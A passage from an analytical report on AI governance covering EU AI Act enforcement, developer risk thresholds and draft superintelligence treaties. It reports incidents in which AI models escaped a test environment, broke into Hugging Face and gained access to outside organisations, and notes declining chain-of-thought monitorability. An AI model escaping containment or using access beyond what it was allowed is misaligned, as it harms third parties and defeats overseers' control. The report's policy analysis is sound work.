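Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must instead show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 in another way. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. But signing doesn't guarantee a legal benefit, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

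### Can these duties stop a model?

The rules can stop a model in two ways, and the one that applies earlier depends on the developer. A signatory to the Code of Practice commits not to continue if it finds an unacceptable risk halfway through training and cannot reduce it. This is formally a conditional prohibition on development as well as release, but the developer decides whether the condition is met and can revise its framework.

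The Commission can also order a provider to act. Christoph describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

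An order to withdraw a model stops its sale in the EU, as a ban would. It comes later, because the Commission must first establish that there is a problem, and the provider may sell the model until then. The order covers only the EU market, so the Californian developer could still use the model in its own offices and sell it in the United States. If the developer has let people download the model, a recall cannot retrieve the copies. In its 2024 answers, the Commission acknowledges that some precautions are harder to take after an open release, and that providers may need to deal with the risks beforehand.

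Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A fine that large is a strong reason to respond to the AI Office. The Act allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for a breach of Article 5.

The AI Office's capacity may limit how often it uses these powers. Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. Pour Demain, a think tank that also backed the open letter, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases in which talks are not sufficient.

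### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after receiving its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

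The European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft by humans or by AI, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described these questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not send them to every such developer because it had already been in close contact with some. It sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. A company that ignores a request receives another, and then risks a fine.

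In October, attention turned to two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One topic of the requests was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself.

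In November the Commission asked more questions, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. The open letter called on the Commission to follow up these requests with every power it has, up to fines and removal from the market.

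### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has any power over them. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute public on 14 October.

The narrow reading relies on Article 2(8), which says the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Article 3(63) supports this reading by excluding models in pre-market research from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes from the two provisions that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), adds that a "provider" is by definition someone who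 places a model on the market. If so, a company has no Article 55 duties for a model it never releases, however dangerous it is.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the "AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). He called it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

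The Commission reads the Act more broadly. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but can enforce the Act if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the event to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This comparison explains why the EU would want the power, but does little to show that the Act grants it. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by losing control of a model. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

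The duties better support the broad reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and Article 52 requires them to give notice as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold, which can be months before release. These provisions would make little sense if nothing before release counted. The Commission made this argument in its 2024 answers, long before the incidents, and said that many of the duties concern the research and development phase.

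But those answers refer to models "intended for" the market, so much may depend on what OpenAI and Anthropic planned to do with the models that escaped. If a company was preparing a model for sale, the Commission can argue that the duty to assess risks from development already applied. That argument is much weaker for a model the company meant to keep for research, such as OpenAI's "internal-only" model in the Hugging Face break-in. If a model already on the EU market also took part in the break-in, the exemption would not cover OpenAI's handling of that model.

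The Code could help the Commission, since OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. They committed to protecting their models and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and to basing development decisions on risk. These commitments will make it awkward for either company to argue that its testing is a purely internal matter. Still, the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act and can't bring exempt activities under the Act.

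On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. What the companies knew would matter to such a case, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI's staff noticed abnormal communications during tests in May and let training continue. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. If the Commission fines either company, the Court of Justice of the European Union may have to decide which reading is right.

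## What do AI developers' own risk thresholds commit them to?

The largest AI developers began writing their own safety policies almost two years before the EU's Code of Practice required signatories to have one. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. For models at that level, the company filters dangerous requests, limits who may use a model without the filters, pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and protects the model from theft.

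A company's rule that it must have a safeguard in place when a model reaches a risk threshold is a risk-based obligation it sets for itself. The rule becomes a conditional prohibition only if the company also promises to stop when it cannot provide the safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such promises in 2023, and in 2026 both reached thresholds that tested their policies.

### One threshold from each company

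Two other well-known policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024). The table shows one threshold from each, based on OpenAI's April 2025 revision and Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025.

| | Anthropic: automated research | OpenAI: "Critical" cybersecurity | Google DeepMind: cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
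| Threshold | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI-driven research doubles the pace of AI progress | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction | A model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
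| Test | No fixed test; the company compares the pace it observes or expects with the earlier pace | Cybersecurity evaluations and expert judgement | Regular evaluations, with an alert that goes off before a model reaches the level |
| Safeguard | Logs of all critical AI development, security research, checks on the models' behaviour, and outside review of risk reports | Measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as after release | Protection against theft, and a reasoned safety case before general release |
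| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council |

In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro model triggered the company's warning for this level but did not reach the level. Google DeepMind's ratings also depend on a forecast of harm, whereas OpenAI's threshold describes only what a model can do.

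Anthropic's threshold comes closest to a formula. The company defines "double the rate of progress" as making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as multiplying compute by nine. Two such years have the effect of multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9), so the rate of progress has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain. This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the work does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

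### The promise made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep a risk below the threshold.

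Of the commitments these companies share, this one is the closest to a ban. It covers development, so a company would have to stop before it had anything to sell, and it makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue. But each signatory sets its own thresholds, can change them, and decides whether it has exceeded them. No authority could punish a signatory for breaking the commitment.

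### What became of the promises to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, ranked models by "AI Safety Levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

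The company dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The change matters most for security. Under the 2025 version, if AI research accelerated dramatically, Anthropic had to at least protect its models against theft by state-backed attackers. In the 2026 version, Anthropic recommends that level of protection to the industry, while its own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security.

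Anthropic justified giving up its promise to pause by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused and the rest went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument is coherent, but every leading company can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before finding out whether keeping it would have had the predicted effect.

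After readers of the policy's February text asked whether it ruled out a pause, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The policy now states that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Any company may pause if it wants to, so a statement to this effect gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to.

OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, was stricter as written than the 2025 revision. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The revision kept two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may release a High model once it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development too. Under the one firm instruction the revision kept, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until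 it has specified what safeguards such a model requires.

Fixed tests, like fixed consequences, have been dropped. Anthropic's first policy specified particular evaluations and called for them every three months. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a general duty to make the case that its models were far enough from each threshold, saying that its best tests changed too often to write into a policy. It also extended the interval to six months. The same announcement disclosed, unusually for a developer, that the company had breached its own policy by finishing one round of tests three days late, and the breach led to the longer interval.

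### When a competitor moves first

*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported the best-known competitor clause, which OpenAI added in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep overall risk from rising meaningfully. These conditions make the clause narrower than the headline suggests, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Google DeepMind's framework has included a similar reservation since February 2025, under which the company's adoption of its safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them.

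Anthropic's current policy also takes competitors into account, but as a reason to do more. It commits the company to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs.

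Anthropic's commitments would apply if it were so far ahead that a delay would do it little harm, or if every other developer were already careful. Both situations seem unlikely, because leading developers are usually only months apart and a company can rarely have strong evidence about every rival's unreleased models and internal security. The commitments would not apply in a close race with at least one careless competitor.

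### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in question, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected in particular to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a survey about use of the model.

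Anthropic revised the threshold again on 8 July. Under the new wording, steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. That is a reasonable aim, but the revision also shows how much freedom a company has when it defines when its own obligations apply.

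The company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. If the yearly gain is ninefold, as in the earlier example, a factor of 1.97 would make it 76-fold, while doubling would make it 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

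METR also spent 11 weeks investigating the acceleration itself, examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. This range is too wide to settle whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of two.

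Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The review was still worth having, because without it the public would have had only Anthropic's statement that the factor was below two.

On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. The disclosure appeared in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based its decision "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and did not specify which models or how much acceleration. A day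 earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration. This is sensible because a company that waits for proof in its test results will already have done the faster research.

The policy required Anthropic to take the measures in the table, not to stop or slow down, and the company had started on several of them. It had launched its security research projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it completed a system for finding ways around its own safeguards, which had to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. In the November filing the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan.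 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that using AI to improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If so, Anthropic is trying to reach the capability described in its threshold for automated research. It therefore has little reason to stop there, and its current policy does not require it to.

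### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's models improved quickly at hacking. GPT-5 scored 27% on a security exercise in August 2025, and a successor scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities.

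Read strictly, the framework would have required OpenAI to halt all development of Astra until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. But the company had so far found only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Without waiting for certainty, it paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, let other work continue, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

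Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown, which the company attributed to Astra and to the break-in at Hugging Face by other OpenAI models. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Staff should pause an activity if the new monitoring system flags a serious violation and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

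OpenAI accepted these real burdens without any law requiring it to, but they were temporary. On 1 September, the company confirmed the model's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had rated a model at that level. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that expert testers had used the model to find unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and that the model had built working attacks on them.

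According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company had released Astra to a limited set of organisations by 4 September and planned to offer it to all paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that the public version restricts cybersecurity work to defence, and that OpenAI is opening the advanced functions in stages through a programme for defenders. The framework's highest danger rating therefore delayed the model and changed the product, but kept it off the market for only about four weeks after the first warning.

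It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. InfoQ reports that OpenAI's own documentation for Astra records a substantial decline in how well monitors can use this reasoning. OpenAI's system also inspects the model's internal activity and its actions. Still, one safeguard became less reliable in a model that needed safeguards more, and OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

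OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite should cover training more fully, because the existing policy focuses on release. As of 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the High and Critical levels.

### What three state laws make binding

GovAI notes that developer frameworks became a foundation for laws in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and regularly send the state summaries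 of the risks from their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who report dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but mostly leaves the company to decide what to promise. It does not set a capability threshold or forbid the release of any model, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. Because a firm promise to pause would have legal force, a cautious lawyer has reason to advise against making one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says the company addresses the law's specific requirements in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the policy may not be a breach of SB 53.

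The maximum fine is about 1/70 of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the computing cost of a training run at the law's threshold. Bad publicity and a public lawsuit by the attorney general may worry a developer more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act requires developers above the same revenue level to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

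Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). METR reviewed Anthropic by agreement, and Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published. Mandatory audits address that weakness, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will find few problems if the framework has weak requirements.

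### Agreed limits on what AI can do

If no company will pause alone, the remaining option is for all of them to accept the same limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for legislation along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the law to require outside evaluators inside companies and to set speed limits that prevent full self-improvement by AI. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

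On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The proposal is a conditional prohibition like the Seoul promise, except that the companies would share the limits instead of each choosing its own.

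Shared limits need a shared measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a text has three words and the model gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. In general, for *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

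perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, the error measure in scaling laws. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity measures the finished model instead of the resources that went into it, so it would reflect an improvement in methods that a compute threshold misses.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could, for example, improve a model's other skills while leaving its text prediction slightly worse than it could be. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at a task such as breaking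 into networks without improving its text prediction.

OpenAI's conduct supports that last objection. When the company decided in August that its models were becoming too dangerous to train at full speed, it paused reinforcement learning.

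## How would a treaty stop superintelligence from being built?

A treaty would oblige governments to impose limits on AI development on every company, university and army within their borders, whereas an agreement among companies applies only to those that join. Researchers have drafted the full text of two such treaties, but no state has signed either. Both would control what a developer needs to build a superintelligence, above all computing power.

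### Miotti's global compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains fourteen draft articles for a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". The cap has two thresholds. States must prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using an AI system above the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Between the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers may proceed if they show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as risk assessments, outside audits and information security.

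The words "possess or use" make the cap retroactive. The draft does not exempt existing models, so a state that joined would have had to end access to GPT-4, which exceeded the limit.

States must also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute a developer needs to build them. This second ban covers the case in which someone finds a method that needs much less compute. It is much harder to apply than a compute limit, because an inspector can add up operations but would struggle to decide whether a system has reached "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Someone could argue that chatbots already on sale meet that description.

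The treaty commits states to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency that would verify compliance, study how to control very powerful AI and adjust the two thresholds. Until the agency exists, each state enforces the rules at home, declares its large concentrations of advanced chips and reports suspected violations to the UN Security Council. The members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti expects them to lower as methods improve.

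The agency may lift the cap on "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence would be safe to build and deploy, so the prohibition is conditional. The draft is weaker on enforcement. It sends disputes to negotiation, sets no penalties for a breach, and lets a state leave with six months' notice. It would enter into force after only two ratifications, which need not include the United States or China.

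### MIRI's draft: the prohibition and the compute limits

In November 2025, a month after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and many of its provisions come from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

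Article I forbids member states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to allow work that materially advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that ability, the draft presumes that any AI development exceeding the compute limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence. A hospital group that exceeded the limits without authorisation while training a model to read X-rays could not use the model's harmless purpose as a defence.

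An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body employs the specialists and coordinates monitoring. The limits they administer depend on the size of a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved techniques only |
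| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Post-training means further training after a model's main run. For models that already existed when the agreement took effect, it covers any new training. The agreement lets people keep using those models, including ones far above the limits, because many are free to download and no government could recall every copy. The rule on post-training is meant to stop anyone from making them much more capable.

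In the middle band, the agreement works like a licensing system. A developer that plans a run of 10²³ FLOP must first give the Technical Body its code, training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The Technical Body may examine the model during training and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. The burden of proof is on the developer, but the draft sets no general standard for when a refusal is justified, so an inspector from either country could block a run by a company from the other for commercial reasons.

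The text bans runs above 10²⁴, but the Technical Body can authorise exceptions for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing, unless a Council member objects. Runs below that threshold need case-by-case approval.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk and about a quarter of the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls its figure a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the driver should brake at once. That is a good argument for a low limit, but it would support 10²³ FLOP just as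 well.

### Chips, factories and research

Within 120 days, each state must gather every set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities that it declares to the Technical Body. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models. States update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days and need approval to move chips. A broken chip counts as working until the Technical Body certifies its destruction.

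Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone supplies a machine that TSMC needs. Taiwan's status complicates its membership, but Taiwan already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the commentary proposes a similar arrangement.

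Inspectors check what the chips at declared facilities are doing. They may use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun a sample of the operator's declared work. They can also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors can't establish that the chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch them off.

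The draft restricts research because a limit on compute would fail if developers learned to do more with less compute. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread across separate sites, and more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would classify each line of research as "controlled", which researchers may do under monitoring, or "banned", which they may not conduct, fund, teach or publish. Drug discovery, climate modelling and other specialised uses would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. According to the commentary, the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which is few enough to monitor.

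### Inspections, force and withdrawal

A member that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, the host country must give access within 24 hours. Each country may face up to 20 of these inspections a year.

A serious weakness of this procedure is that the two countries most able to build superintelligence, the United States and China, would be the hardest to inspect against their will. The Council acts by consensus, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries everything the Technical Body learns and by relying on their intelligence services. A veto would also raise suspicion.

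Article XII covers enforcement. If credible evidence shows that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, members should begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, or in an emergency, a state may sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb a facility. The action must be necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians and end once the threat does. The state must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It does not need the Council's permission to act, but the Council reviews the action afterwards.

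Members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but the article also applies to countries that never signed and so never made that promise. The commentary cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes show that states will use force for such a purpose, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and the threat would be much less credible against a country that did.

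The Technical Body can change the thresholds, subject to a veto by either Council member. In an emergency, its director can change them alone for 30 days. Amendments to the articles need only the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could rewrite the agreement for every other member. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After leaving, it remains a possible target under Article XII. These terms are much harsher than Miotti's. The commentary justifies them with the example of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

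### What sixteen chips can do

The chip limit and the compute limits are meant to work together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. If a developer achieves half of that in practice, 16 chips perform

16 × ½ × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Dividing each limit by this speed gives the time a cluster of the largest unregistered size would need to reach it:

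| Limit | Seconds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 1.25 million | About two weeks |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 12.5 million | Nearly five months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on all training) | 125 million | About four years |

Scher and colleagues give times half as long, about a week and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

The 16-chip limit thus does little to enforce the approval requirement. Someone with an unregistered cluster could pass 10²² FLOP in two weeks, and only a tip-off or an inspection would reveal it. The limit is much better at enforcing the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, since few people would spend years on one run while their equipment aged. The post-training ban falls in between, but five months is a tolerable wait for someone who wants to improve a powerful model that is already free to download, so this ban seems the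 most exposed to small-scale cheating.

A lower chip limit would lengthen all these times, but inspectors would have to find smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit. MIRI's *Summary* compares the cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. But MIRI admits that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of this size reliably. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* tightened the definition, so that a cluster must also be registered if its chips have more memory than 16 H100s.

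The same arithmetic applies if a government expels the inspectors. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours and 10²⁶ in 23 days. The chip limit wouldn't prevent this, because the centre is already registered. Stopping the government would depend on the other members noticing and responding within days or weeks. Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy their AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to keep the benefits of existing AI, and because they trust monitoring to give enough warning.

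### A treaty that requires oversight

A treaty can also use a compute threshold to trigger obligations instead of a ban. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of them work, first outlined the treaty in 2024. Government AI safety institutes, such as the British one, would set and revise the threshold. A developer above it would have to let the institutes test its model at intervals during training, and pass audits of its security and management. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use.

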